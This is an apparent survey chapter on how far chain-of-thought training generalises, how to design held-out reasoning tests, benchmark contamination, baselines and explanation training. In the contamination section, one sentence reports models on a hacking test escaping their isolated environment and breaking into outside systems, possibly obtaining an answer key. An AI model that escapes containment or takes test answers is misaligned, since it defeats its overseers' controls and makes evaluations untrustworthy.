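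Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, put a limit on how errors build up over a chain of steps. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of getting each step wrong when every earlier step is right. This is because any chain with an error has a first wrong step, and the model had correct results to work from until then. For example, if the chance of such an error is 1% at each step, the model will fail on at most 9% of nine-step problems.

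Their theorem expresses this in terms of the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

R ≤ (Bk / ln 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

R is the expected loss on the final answer to the new task, and R₁ to R_T are the expected losses on its steps. The model writes k tokens per step, and B is the largest possible loss on one token. The factor multiplying the sum of the step losses does not depend on the number of steps, but the sum itself can grow with every step. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which the model never recovers from an error and the final loss is at least half the sum, so no general argument could give a much tighter bound.

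The bound requires low losses on the situations that come up in the new task. If the training steps come from other situations, the bound gains an extra term for the mismatch, similar to the divergence in the Ben-David bound. Nothing keeps that term small when a step is missing from training.

To test this, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to transform strings of six Greek letters using five operations: reversing the string, swapping letters for their partners, doubling every letter, removing consecutive repeats and moving the first letter to the end. Each prompt listed the operations to apply, in order. One training set had only one-step problems, another had only three-step problems, and a third mixed three-step and five-step problems. Each set contained about 5,000 steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new problems.

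| Training problems | Written steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three- and five-step | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| One-step | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Three-step | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Three- and five-step | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

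Accumulated errors explain only part of the decline. The model trained on one-step problems solved 91.8% of three-step problems. If its steps had been equally reliable in longer chains, it would have solved about 0.918³ = 77% of nine-step problems. It solved 22%, so the steps became less reliable in longer chains. The cause is probably a mismatch between training and test, since the model had never had to pick out the next operation from a list of nine. Training on three-step problems greatly reduced the shortfall but did not remove it.

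Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 30,000 examples from a collection of mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. One of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 64% before this training, 79% after training on worked solutions, and 19% after training on answers alone. The researchers describe the two sets of problems as belonging to the same family, so this is better evidence that training on worked solutions helps than that models can solve unseen tasks.

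### How complete the written steps must be

Written steps can be more or less complete, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, studied how much this matters. One of their tasks is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list, which means the longest run of rising numbers that one can get by skipping some of the others. For the list 48, 49, 26, 47, the written solution goes through the numbers in turn:

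- 48 has nothing before it, so the longest run ending there has length 1.
- 49 can follow 48, which makes a run of 2.
- 26 can't follow either of the earlier numbers, so its run has length 1.
- 47 can follow 26, which makes another run of 2.

The solution also keeps track of the longest run so far, and the answer is 2.

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and tested them on lists of 10. Models trained on answers alone scored 97% on the training lengths and 14% on the new length, while models trained on full solutions scored 99.5% and 75%. In a second task, counting the routes along a row of squares when some squares are forbidden, models trained on answers alone scored 21% on the new length and models trained on full solutions scored 81%. Increasing the training data to 10 million examples did not close the gap. Models trained on answers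 alone were nearly perfect on the training lengths but reached only about 30% on the new ones.

These tests are easier than they may look, because the new lengths lie between the two training lengths and the first ten steps for a list of 16 are the same as the steps for a list of 10. A model trained on full solutions has so practised every part of the test, but a model trained on answers alone has never had to give the answer for a list of 10.

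Wang and colleagues offer a theorem based on this overlap, but it treats a test problem as covered only if some training solution begins with the problem's whole sequence of steps. There are about 10^17 lists of ten numbers between 1 and 50, so even 10 million examples would cover almost none of them. The models must have done well because they learned a rule for the next step that works on any list.

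The researchers randomly deleted steps from the solutions, keeping 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the steps. Models trained on more complete solutions did better on the new lengths. With 1,000 to 10,000 examples, models trained on full solutions scored 55% to 75%, while those trained on less complete solutions scored below 40%. Models also did badly in preliminary runs that always left out a fixed portion of the steps. These results show that gaps in a solution are harmful, but the experiment did not directly test whether splitting a complete solution into even smaller steps would help.

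A simple formula estimates the harm from leaving steps out of training. It assumes that only one sequence of steps leads to the right answer, and that the model gets each omitted step right with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others. If training left out l of the steps, the model reaches the right answer with probability (1 − ε)^l. With ε = 0.2 and five omitted steps, that is 33%. Real problems can often be solved in more than one way, so the formula is probably too pessimistic for them.

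Faulty steps seem to do less damage than missing ones. When Liang and colleagues corrupted parts of 20% of the steps in their three-step training set, accuracy on seven-step problems was 91%, about the same as with clean data. Pretraining may account for some of the difference, because Liang and colleagues' model had been extensively pretrained and the models in Wang and colleagues' deletion experiments on lists and routes had not.

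Repeating information where the model needs it also helps. Wang and colleagues used a task that involved working out equations from data and then applying them, and compared solutions that did and did not restate the relevant facts before each step. Restating the facts raised accuracy on new problems from 13% to 95% in one version of the task and from 56% to 95% in another.

### Practice at combining steps

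A developer might try to save effort by teaching a model each step separately and leaving it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with operations on data structures, the formats in which programs store information. A single-step problem might ask for the list [1, 2, 3] with a 4 inserted at a given place. A combined problem might ask for an insertion, a deletion and another insertion, each applied to the result of the last. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train some copies of a model on single-step problems and others on combined problems, for the same number of training steps.

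Training on single steps improved performance on those steps but helped little or not at all on problems that mixed insertions with deletions. Training on combined problems improved both. The difference was largest for a task that required the model to build several partial results and then merge them. All the models scored nearly perfectly on its individual steps, but the scores of those trained on single steps quickly fell to almost zero on the full task as it grew longer. He and colleagues suggest that errors compound, and that combined problems produce intermediate results unlike anything in single-step training.

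A model has to learn which earlier result to use next. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, call this routing and treat it as separate from the skill of carrying out a step. For example, someone solving two equations who finds from the first that x = 2y + 1 needs to know how to substitute, and also has to remember to use that result in the second. In experiments with string transformations, the team left a skill or a routing pattern out of reinforcement learning. Adding isolated examples of it did not make up for the omission, but adding combined problems that used it did.

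Liang and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They left one of their five operations out of all the multi-step training problems, so the model practised it only on its own. The model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on which operation was left out. If the test operations were chosen at random, about 87% of those problems included that operation, so most of the model's successes must have involved it. Whether such a combination counts as a new kind of reasoning or just a longer exercise is a question of test design.

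The format of the written steps probably explains some of the disagreement. In Liang and colleagues' data, each step restates the current string and the remaining operations, so a step in the middle of a chain looks much like a new problem. When they removed this information, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%. Their model had also practised combining the other four operations, whereas the models He and colleagues trained on single steps had not practised combining any. So a model may not need to practise every operation in combination with others, but it does need some practice at combining operations.

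### Finding out which steps a task needs

A model that can carry out and combine the right steps must also know which ones to use. The experiments mostly make this easy. The parity tasks include about 40 demonstrations, the string problems list the operations in order, and Wang and colleagues' counting tasks always use the same procedure. A question such as why the grass is wet comes with neither demonstrations nor a list of operations, so the model has to recognise from the wording that it should propose causes and compare them.

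Composition therefore answers the argument against listing tasks only under certain conditions. The training data must include every step, in a form that the model can reuse in new positions. The model must have been trained on varied combinations of steps, and it must write out its steps with the information that later steps need. It must also be able to identify which steps a new task requires, using demonstrations, instructions or what it learned in pretraining.

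When all these conditions hold, a model trained on a few dozen tasks can learn to solve 100,000, but the training tasks still have to cover every step. That is easy to check for string operations, because the researchers chose all five. There is no agreed list of the steps in legal or medical reasoning, so a developer who trains a model on thousands of cases cannot be sure they cover every step.

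## How to test a model on reasoning it was not trained on

Nobody can check that a training set covers every step in legal or medical reasoning, but researchers can leave one kind of reasoning out of training and then test the model on it. For example, to find out whether training on deduction helps with abduction, a team might fine-tune a model on puzzles about what follows if it rains, then test it on puzzles about why the grass is wet. The team has to decide what to keep out of training, check that the test is new to the model, choose another model for comparison, and measure the difference. A mistake in any of these steps can make it look as if transfer happened when it didn't, or hide transfer that did happen.

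### Choosing what to hold out

Researchers can hold out material at four levels, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- *New items:* the test puzzles are new, but come from the same source as the training puzzles.
- *New datasets:* the task is the same, but other people wrote the test puzzles, with their own wording and habits.
- *New task clusters:* training leaves out every dataset for the task and for closely related tasks.
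- *New reasoning types:* training leaves out every problem that needs a certain kind of inference, whatever the subject. To hold out abduction, the team would have to remove medical diagnosis and fault-finding as well as wet grass.

A high score at one level is weak evidence of a high score at the next. In *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, Bowman (2013) trained a small neural network from scratch to label the logical relation between two short sentences, such as "most dogs bark" and "no dogs bark". The data contained about 12,000 sentence pairs in about 200 sets. All the pairs in a set followed the same reasoning pattern and had the same correct label, and at most one word varied among them.

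When Bowman held out a random 15% of every set, the network labelled all the held-out pairs correctly. Bowman then chose three target sets and removed increasing amounts of related training data: the target set alone, every set with the same reasoning pattern, or every set that compared the same two quantifiers (words such as "most" and "no"). The table gives the percentage accuracy on the target set.

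| Quantifiers in the target set | Target set removed | Same pattern removed | Same quantifier pair removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most, no | 100 | 100 | 93.6 |
| Two, all | 0 | 100 | 94.7 |
| Some, no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averages over all the test data hid the failures. When only the "some, no" set was left out of training, the network scored 97.7% overall but 0% on that set.

In the "two, all" row, accuracy rose from 0% to 100% even though Bowman had removed more data. This can happen because all the pairs in a set have the same label, so a network that gives the pattern one label gets them all right or all wrong. The dozens of pairs in a set are therefore closer to one observation than to dozens.

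Missing information in the training data partly explains the zeros in the last row. "Some dogs bark" and "no dogs bark" are exact opposites, so one of them must be true. Without training pairs that compare "some" with "no", the other data support only the weaker conclusion that the two sentences cannot both be true. The network gave that weaker label 84% of the time in the strictest setting, which was arguably the best inference available to it. But it also gave the weaker label when it had trained on the same comparison with other words in place of "bark", so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. Before treating a low score as a failure of reasoning, a researcher needs to check that the training data contain enough information to determine the answer.

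Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, held out whole clusters of tasks to test FLAN, a Google language model of 137 billion parameters fine-tuned on 62 datasets with instructions that described each task in plain English. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and counted a dataset as unseen only if every dataset in its cluster was absent from training. Some earlier researchers had required only that the dataset itself be absent. Under the stricter rule, Wei and colleagues had to fine-tune a separate model for each cluster they tested.

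FLAN's evaluation also excluded some related task clusters from training. For the test of whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another, it excluded paraphrase detection too, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is a similar task. But the clusters grouped examples by task rather than by type of inference. FLAN still trained on reading comprehension questions, which can require the reader to work out whether a statement follows from a passage.

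Fine-tuning improved results on most of the held-out clusters. In a separate experiment, average performance on three held-out clusters rose as the researchers increased the training clusters from one to seven, although adding sentiment analysis helped little. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at the held-out tasks after fine-tuning, so testing only a small model could have led to the opposite conclusion.

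*StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models, from 108 tasks to 44, which contain 356 subtasks. The remaining tasks have checkable answers and a rule that a model could infer from a few examples without much outside knowledge. In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) then trained models to write down a general rule after seeing three solved examples. They held out 28 subtasks for testing, including matching brackets, judging causes and converting units.

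They also defined stricter splits and estimated how far each was from the training data. To do this, they trained a small network to predict a language model's accuracy on held-out material from its accuracy on familiar subtasks. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explained.

| Held out | R² | Average prediction error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New items only | 0.91 | 3.1 |
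| 28 subtasks | 0.68 | 6.2 |
| 19 tasks | 0.38 | 9.4 |
| 7 categories | 0.15 | 12.8 |

Performance on familiar subtasks predicted performance on the 28 held-out subtasks fairly well, but was almost no help in predicting performance on whole held-out categories. The stricter splits also have fewer separate things to test.

All these subtasks passed through the same filter and have the same format, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the held-out ones are probably easier to transfer to than tasks from elsewhere. The split between training and held-out subtasks is also not always clear. Their inventory lists Boolean expressions and elementary mathematics as training subtasks, but a later analysis treats both as out-of-distribution.

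### Harder, combined and unfamiliar problems

A held-out task can be new in several ways. *OMEGA*, from June 2025, separately tests three of them, which Sun and colleagues call exploratory, compositional and transformative generalisation. For each test, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on 1,000 problems. They then tested it on more problems of the trained kind and on problems of the new kind. Testing both is important because a model that never learned the training problems has nothing to transfer.

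The exploratory tests use harder problems that can be solved with the same method. One model trained on easy logic puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out who has what. It solved about 30% before training, and its accuracy rose by 61 percentage points on puzzles of the trained difficulty and by 53 points on harder ones. Geometry training transferred much less, with gains of 31 points at the trained difficulty and 8 points on harder problems. Sun and colleagues report average gains across subjects of 38 and 19 points. Accuracy on the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems stayed at 3%, whether the model trained on the two easiest levels or on all four levels below the hardest.

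The compositional tests combine two skills that the model practised separately. In one test, the model trained on interpreting polygons and on counting nested patterns, then had to count nested shapes inside polygons. Across the tests, the model improved greatly on the separate skills, but the improvement almost never carried over to the combination.

For the transformative tests, the usual method fails or becomes impractical. In one case, the model trained on finding roots of polynomials such as −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240. A solver can list the possible fractions, try them one by one, and factorise the polynomial when one works. The test included

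x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

which has no fractional roots. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵. One solution is t⁵ = 8, and this gives x ≈ 0.196.

Accuracy on transformative problems, which are meant to need a new strategy, stayed near zero in most settings. The exception involved the rank of a matrix, where the untrained model did unusually well on these problems and training made it worse. The model evidently had some way of solving them and stopped using it. A low score on a transformative test can therefore mean either that the model lacks the skill or that training strengthened a competing habit. A comparison model trained on something unrelated would help distinguish the two.

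These results come from one small 2025 model, and Sun and colleagues found similar patterns in a mathematical version of the test. The results are poor evidence about the strongest current models, but the test design still works for any model whose fine-tuning data the researcher controls.

### When a new combination computes an old function

A test can use a combination of steps that never appeared in training and still require no new reasoning. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with operations on strings of letters, such as keeping only the vowels, finding the most frequent letter, and sorting the letters.

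Keeping only the vowels of "banana" gives "aaa", taking the most frequent letter of that gives "a", and sorting leaves "a". Moving the vowel step to the end also gives "a". The two sequences give the same result for every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel, but not for "pepper", where putting the vowel step first gives "e" and putting it last gives an empty string.

Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences of operations equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They trained small transformers from scratch on some sequences and tested them on others. In one experiment the operations were random letter substitutions, so practically every sequence computed a different function. Models trained only on final answers scored 0% on new sequences, while models trained on the intermediate results were nearly perfect.

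With the vowel, sorting and similar operations, the models trained only on answers often seemed to generalise. Their accuracy rose from 4% when no test sequences were equivalent to a training sequence to 70% when all were. The team counted two sequences as equivalent here if they gave the same output for as little as 1% of inputs. When the team required 95% agreement instead, the models scored 84% on sequences that supposedly had no equivalent in training, because many partial matches remained.

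Some test designs create equivalent sequences by accident. Researchers sometimes pad short sequences with steps that do nothing, so that all sequences have the same length. Moving one of these steps produces a different sequence that computes the same function. Models trained only on answers were nearly perfect on random splits of such data.

The effect also appears with a pretrained model and real programs. The team fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of code from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that has several programs for the same task. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs for the task being tested, and only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings made little difference.

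Pruthi and colleagues argue that a combination is out-of-distribution only if it computes a function that no training combination computes. In rule puzzles, too, two questions can look like different tasks but compute the same function. Asking whether a statement follows from the facts and rules always has the same right answer as asking whether its denial contradicts them.

A function that is new to the model does not necessarily require a new type of reasoning, since the model may be able to compute it with steps it has practised. But functions shared between training and test matter in studies of explanation training, because they can raise the score of a model trained only on labels without teaching it to compose steps. This makes explanations look less useful than they are.

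The same experiments showed that a model can fail a test just because a familiar operation appears in a new position, as in the parity experiment. Module coverage is the extent to which each operation appears in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, in training and in the test. The team measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the test relies on placements that were rare in training. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch in positions grew, even for models trained on intermediate results. To isolate the effect of a new function, a test has to use the operations in the positions where they appeared in training.

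### Five routes for contamination

Holding abduction out of fine-tuning does not remove it from pretraining. Nwadike and colleagues separate dataset contamination, where training data contain the test items or near copies, from task contamination, where they contain other examples of the same task. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, published in August, distinguish five types according to the safeguards that fail to stop them:

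- *Direct:* the test item was in the training data, perhaps in a paraphrase or translation.
- *Derivative:* the item is private but its source is public, as when someone writes a medical question from a published case report.
- *Temporal:* the item asks for a prediction, but the outcome became known before training ended.
- *Distributional:* the item is new, but training contained so many with the same pattern that the model can answer without the intended reasoning.
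- *Acquired:* the model finds the answer during the test, for example in a leftover file or on the web.

Keeping the test set private prevents only direct contamination. Acquired contamination depends on what happens during each run of the test, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is published. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems, although accounts differ on whether they obtained an answer key.

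Distributional contamination is a particular problem for tests of unseen reasoning. Suppose pretraining included thousands of short passages in which someone sees wet grass and concludes that it rained. Given a new puzzle about a wet lawn and a wet driveway, the model could answer "rain" without comparing any explanations.

Angulo and colleagues suggest making changes that leave the required reasoning intact, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant sentence. Researchers should choose the changes before scoring, then report results for the original and altered items with their margins of error. A larger drop than chance would explain suggests the model depended on the pattern. In a good variant of the wet-grass puzzle, the driveway is dry. Rain would have wet the driveway too, so the sprinkler becomes the better explanation, and a model that always answers "rain" would get it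 wrong.

A model that had practised abduction thoroughly in pretraining would pass all these variants. Whether that practice counts as contamination depends on what the researchers claim. Angulo and colleagues count earlier exposure as contamination only when it lets a model reach its score without the ability the score is supposed to show. Earlier practice is therefore compatible with a claim that the model can do abduction, but it undermines a claim that the model learned abduction from training on deduction.

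Few published results deal with these problems. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine model reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Of the 38 documents that they could code, 5% fully described controls for direct contamination and 8% for distributional contamination. None addressed all five types. The coders often disagreed, so the percentages are rough.

### What freshly generated problems solve

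One way to avoid leaked test items is to generate them when the test begins. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) did this for 44 kinds of problem, including arithmetic, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. By their estimate, each kind has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. Even a training corpus containing 10¹² of them would cover less than 0.1% of the total, so a randomly generated problem would almost certainly not be in it.

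Generated problems have other advantages. A program can find all the right answers, so the model does not lose marks for giving one that the test's designers overlooked. The designers can also adjust the difficulty, for example by changing the number of disks in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 moves, or about 3,060 tokens by the team's estimate. The team leaves out puzzles whose answers would exceed a model's output limit, because a failure there would not be evidence about the model's reasoning.

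The generators can produce many new problems, but the 44 tasks stay the same. Some of the variety is superficial, such as the letters that label the pegs in the Tower of Hanoi, and many texts explain how to solve that puzzle. Srivastava and colleagues say they guard against memorised problems but not against learning the general method, which they regard as a real ability worth measuring. That is reasonable for a test of skill, but a test of transfer has to establish where the model learned the method, and fresh problems cannot show that.

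Angulo and colleagues are more optimistic and list a published generator as a remedy for distributional contamination too. A generator makes it easy to produce altered puzzles and check whether accuracy drops. But if it produces only more puzzles of a familiar pattern, the contamination remains. Testing new reasoning requires new kinds of problem, which the designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles try to provide.

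### Choosing the comparison model

The most obvious comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. This accounts for what the model already knew and can reveal damage as well as improvement, as in the matrix problems. But a gain over the earlier model does not show which part of the training caused it. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that reinforcement learning can raise Qwen models' scores by more than 10 points even when the rewards are random or wrong.

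The comparison has to match the claim. To show that explanations help, a team should compare explanation training with label-only training on the same questions. To show that training on deduction helps with abduction, it could compare the deduction-trained model with a copy trained on an unrelated task that has the same answer format and a similar amount of data.

The size of a gain can depend heavily on this choice. The table gives accuracy on held-out subtasks in Wang and colleagues' BIG-Bench experiment. All rows use Qwen3-4B, and the last column shows the advantage of their full method over each alternative.

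| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Advantage of full method (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on many tasks, without writing rules | 28.7 | 34.3 |
| Untrained, writes a rule before answering | 38.3 | 24.7 |
| Untrained, sees solved examples | 53.3 | 9.7 |
| Trained with the full method, but writes no rule in the test | 55.6 | 7.4 |
| Untrained, with a prompt that another model improved | 56.9 | 6.1 |
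| Full method: trained, writes a rule before answering | 63.0 | – |

The 34-point advantage is real but uninformative, because the alternative training made the model much worse than before. The improved prompt is a stronger baseline, and the comparison with it suggests that much of the benefit was available without training.

The paper reports gains of 120% on the training subtasks and 18% on the held-out ones, relative to the untrained model's scores. These are gains of 35 and 10 percentage points. The untrained model scored 29% on the training subtasks and 53% on the held-out ones, so the held-out subtasks were easier for it. Equal scores on both after training would therefore not show that the model had transferred everything it learned.

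### Why the number of types matters more than the number of items

Suppose a team tests a model on several held-out reasoning types and uses the average to estimate how it would do on others. The result varies for two reasons. Some types are harder for the model than others, and within a type, it gets some items right and others wrong. With k types and n items in each, the standard error of the average is

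SE = √(σ²/k + s²/(kn))

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's true scores across types, and s is the standard deviation of its result on a single item. If the model gets half the items right, s is 50 points. The table assumes this and sets σ at 15 points.

| Reasoning types | Items per type | Total items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 6.7 |
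| 28 | 18 | 504 | 3.6 |
| 28 | 10,000 | 280,000 | 2.8 |

Adding items to each type reduces only the s²/(kn) part of the formula. With five types, the standard error cannot fall below 15/√5, or about 6.7 points, however many items each type has. With 28 types, the minimum is 15/√28, or about 2.8 points. A test with 504 items spread over 28 types is more precise than one with 50,000 items from five types.

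The 95% confidence interval extends at least 19 points on either side of the average with five types, and at least 6 points with 28. The same formula works for gains from training, with σ as the standard deviation of the gains across types. If that standard deviation is 15 points, an average gain of 10 points could easily be luck over five types but would be fairly strong evidence of transfer over 28. The team should calculate the gain for each type before averaging, so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

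In Bowman's mildest setting, the network scored 100%, 0% and 0% on the three target sets. The average is 33%, with a standard error of 33 percentage points, even though each set contained dozens of sentence pairs.

The formula assumes that the held-out types are independent. If 28 subtasks came in seven groups of four, and the scores within each group always rose and fell together, the test would have only seven independent results and a standard error of at least 5.7 points. The formula also assumes that the types are a random sample of those the researchers care about. There is no complete list of kinds of reasoning, so nobody can draw a random sample of them all, and even a precise average may not hold for a kind of inference unlike those in the test.

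### Errors that make transfer look larger or smaller

If the training and test problems share an answer format, training can raise a model's test score without improving its reasoning. For example, before training, a model might reason correctly on 60% of the test problems but put its answer where the marking program can find it only 70% of the time. If the two are independent, it scores 42%. Training on unrelated puzzles with the same format could raise that to 60% just by teaching the model where to put its answer.

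Some of FLAN's improvement may have been of this kind. Wei and colleagues listed the possible answers with classification questions, both in training and in the test. When they fine-tuned on the same tasks without written instructions, performance on unseen tasks was much worse, so learning to follow instructions was an important part of the gain. FLAN beat the original model on only three of seven tasks that mostly involved completing a text, which the original model already did in pretraining.

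A change in answer format can also hide transfer. A model fine-tuned only on yes-or-no questions may answer "yes" when asked what made the grass wet. A researcher can check for this by marking a sample of answers by hand, or by giving both models a few examples of the required format.

A weak baseline exaggerates the benefit of the method being tested. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, a small model scored 0.6% on induction tasks when it saw solved examples and answered directly, and 29% when told to reason step by step. Adding a written strategy raised the score to 41%, a gain of 40 points over direct answers but only 12 over step-by-step reasoning alone.

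Choosing prompts using examples from the test task also inflates results. In FLAN's best-known result, the model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The model had not trained on those tasks, but the researchers used labelled development examples from each dataset to choose the instruction wording that worked best.

On a very hard test, a model can improve while its score stays near zero. Suppose each problem needs five correct steps, and training raises the model's reliability on each step from 30% to 50%. If the steps are independent, the share of problems it solves rises only from 0.2% to 3%. Marking each step separately would make the improvement easier to see.

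Results also depend on when the team tests the model. During training on long reasoning traces, accuracy on other tasks can dip before it recovers, so a team that tests only one early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) may wrongly conclude that the training did harm. Testing many checkpoints and reporting the best overstates the benefit, since some will score well by luck. The team can avoid both mistakes by testing throughout training and choosing the final checkpoint using data that is not part of the test.

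## Training on short explanations and what carries over to other tasks

Short explanations are cheap to add to a training set, because crowdworkers or a larger model can write a sentence or two for each example. Many researchers have tested whether training on them helps with the task they explain. Fewer have tested whether it helps with other tasks, and most of those tasks were closely related to the original.

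### How explanation training works

For the puzzle about the muddy dog, a developer can add the reason to the label "yes" in several ways:

- *Reason first:* the model learns to write "Rain wets the grass, and wet grass means a muddy dog, so yes."
- *Reason last:* the model learns to write "Yes, because rain wets the grass, and wet grass means a muddy dog."
- *Separate targets:* the puzzle appears twice in the training set, once with "yes" as the target and once with the reason.

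The order matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the tokens before it. A model trained to put the reason first has to write a reason at test time before it answers. The answer can build on that reason, but a mistake in the reason can also lead to a wrong answer. With the other two formats, the model can answer without writing an explanation. Any gain in accuracy must then come from how the explanations changed the model's weights during training.

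Developers also choose how much the explanation counts in the loss. Usually the loss is an average over all the tokens that the model learns to produce. If the label has 2 tokens and the reason has 98, the label accounts for only 2% of the tokens, and the model may learn it poorly. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, compared this pooled loss with one that averages labels and reasons separately:

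Pooled loss = (S_label + S_reason) / (n_label + n_reason)

Separate losses = S_label / n_label + S_reason / n_reason

S is the total loss on the label tokens or the reason tokens in a training batch, and n is the number of those tokens. With separate losses, the label counts as much as the reason, however long the reason is.

The team collected 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of language-understanding task, such as detecting a writer's stance. They gave Hunyuan-turbo, a large model from Tencent, each question with its correct label and had it explain why the label was correct. They then fine-tuned Qwen1.5 models of different sizes. The table gives average scores on new items from five tasks, where each model had been trained on the task being tested.

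| Training format | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Reason first | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Reason last | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate targets, pooled loss | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate targets, separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only the version with separate losses beat label-only training at every model size. The version that put the reason first did worst, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Annotators looked at 400 questions that a 7-billion-parameter model got right when it answered directly and wrong when it reasoned first. Most errors were misreadings of the text, not faulty logic. These tasks often depend on one or two key phrases, and a model that discusses the whole text has more chances to misread something.

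### Why a reason might help with a new task

The labels in a training set can fit several rules, as the dog puzzle labels fit both the strict and the lenient rule. Including a reason with each label might show the model which rule to learn. Suppose a training puzzle mentions neither rain nor a sprinkler and asks whether the grass is wet. The answer "no" fits both rules, but "No, because nothing in the puzzle guarantees it" fits the strict rule better. A model that learned to give this reason might also answer "no" when asked whether wet grass means it rained.

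Many reasons would not help in this way. For example, "Rain wets the grass, and wet grass means a muddy dog" is a good reason for "yes" under either rule. Even an informative reason might not help, because a model could learn to write it and still choose its labels by some other rule.

Psychologists have found that explaining helps people find general rules. In a 1994 experiment by Michelene Chi and colleagues, school students who explained each sentence of a text about blood circulation to themselves learned more than students who read the text twice. In a 2010 experiment by Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo, people studied two kinds of robot. Body shape predicted the kind for most of the robots, and foot shape, which was harder to notice, predicted it for all of them. People who explained why each robot belonged to its kind were more likely to discover the foot rule than people who described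 the robots. But a 2013 follow-up found that explaining can make learning worse when a pattern has exceptions, because people apply the pattern too widely.

These people had to come up with their own explanations, whereas a model trained on explanations usually learns to reproduce someone else's. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis more directly in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained small neural networks from scratch to imitate an expert player in a simple visual game. The objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the player earned a reward for picking the odd one out. In the training games, the correct object was the odd one out in all three respects, so a rule based on colour, shape or texture alone fitted every example.

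Each network also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of these features. In the test games, one object had an odd colour, another an odd shape and another an odd texture. Networks trained on explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the odd shape, and the same pattern held for the other features. The correct choices in training had been the same for every network, so the explanations must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that an explanation can determine which rule a network learns, at least when it names the relevant feature and the network has seen that feature in training.

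Lampinen and colleagues also tested a held-out feature by prompting a language model rather than training one. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict the next token. In a text version of the game, the player experiments to find out whether colour, shape or texture earns the reward. The prompt contained four worked games in which the answer was always one of two features, while the answer in the test game was the third. Chinchilla generalised to the third feature only when the worked games included explanations or reasoning, and did so most reliably when they included both.

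This is a weaker test of new reasoning than it may seem. Chinchilla already knew words for all three features from pretraining. In the worked game the paper prints, the player tries each feature in turn and rules out the ones that earn nothing. If the other worked games were similar, the model had already seen the experiment it needed and only had to apply it when the result was different.

### Early transfer tests

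In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected human explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They trained GPT, an early OpenAI model, to write similar explanations, and trained BERT to answer the questions with GPT's explanations as extra input. This raised BERT's accuracy on the development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%. BERT scored 65.5% when trained with human explanations but tested without any.

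The team then used the same GPT model to write explanations for SWAG, which asks what happens next in a scene, and Story Cloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story. They trained BERT again on each dataset with these explanations, so only the ability to write explanations had to transfer. Accuracy fell slightly on both datasets.

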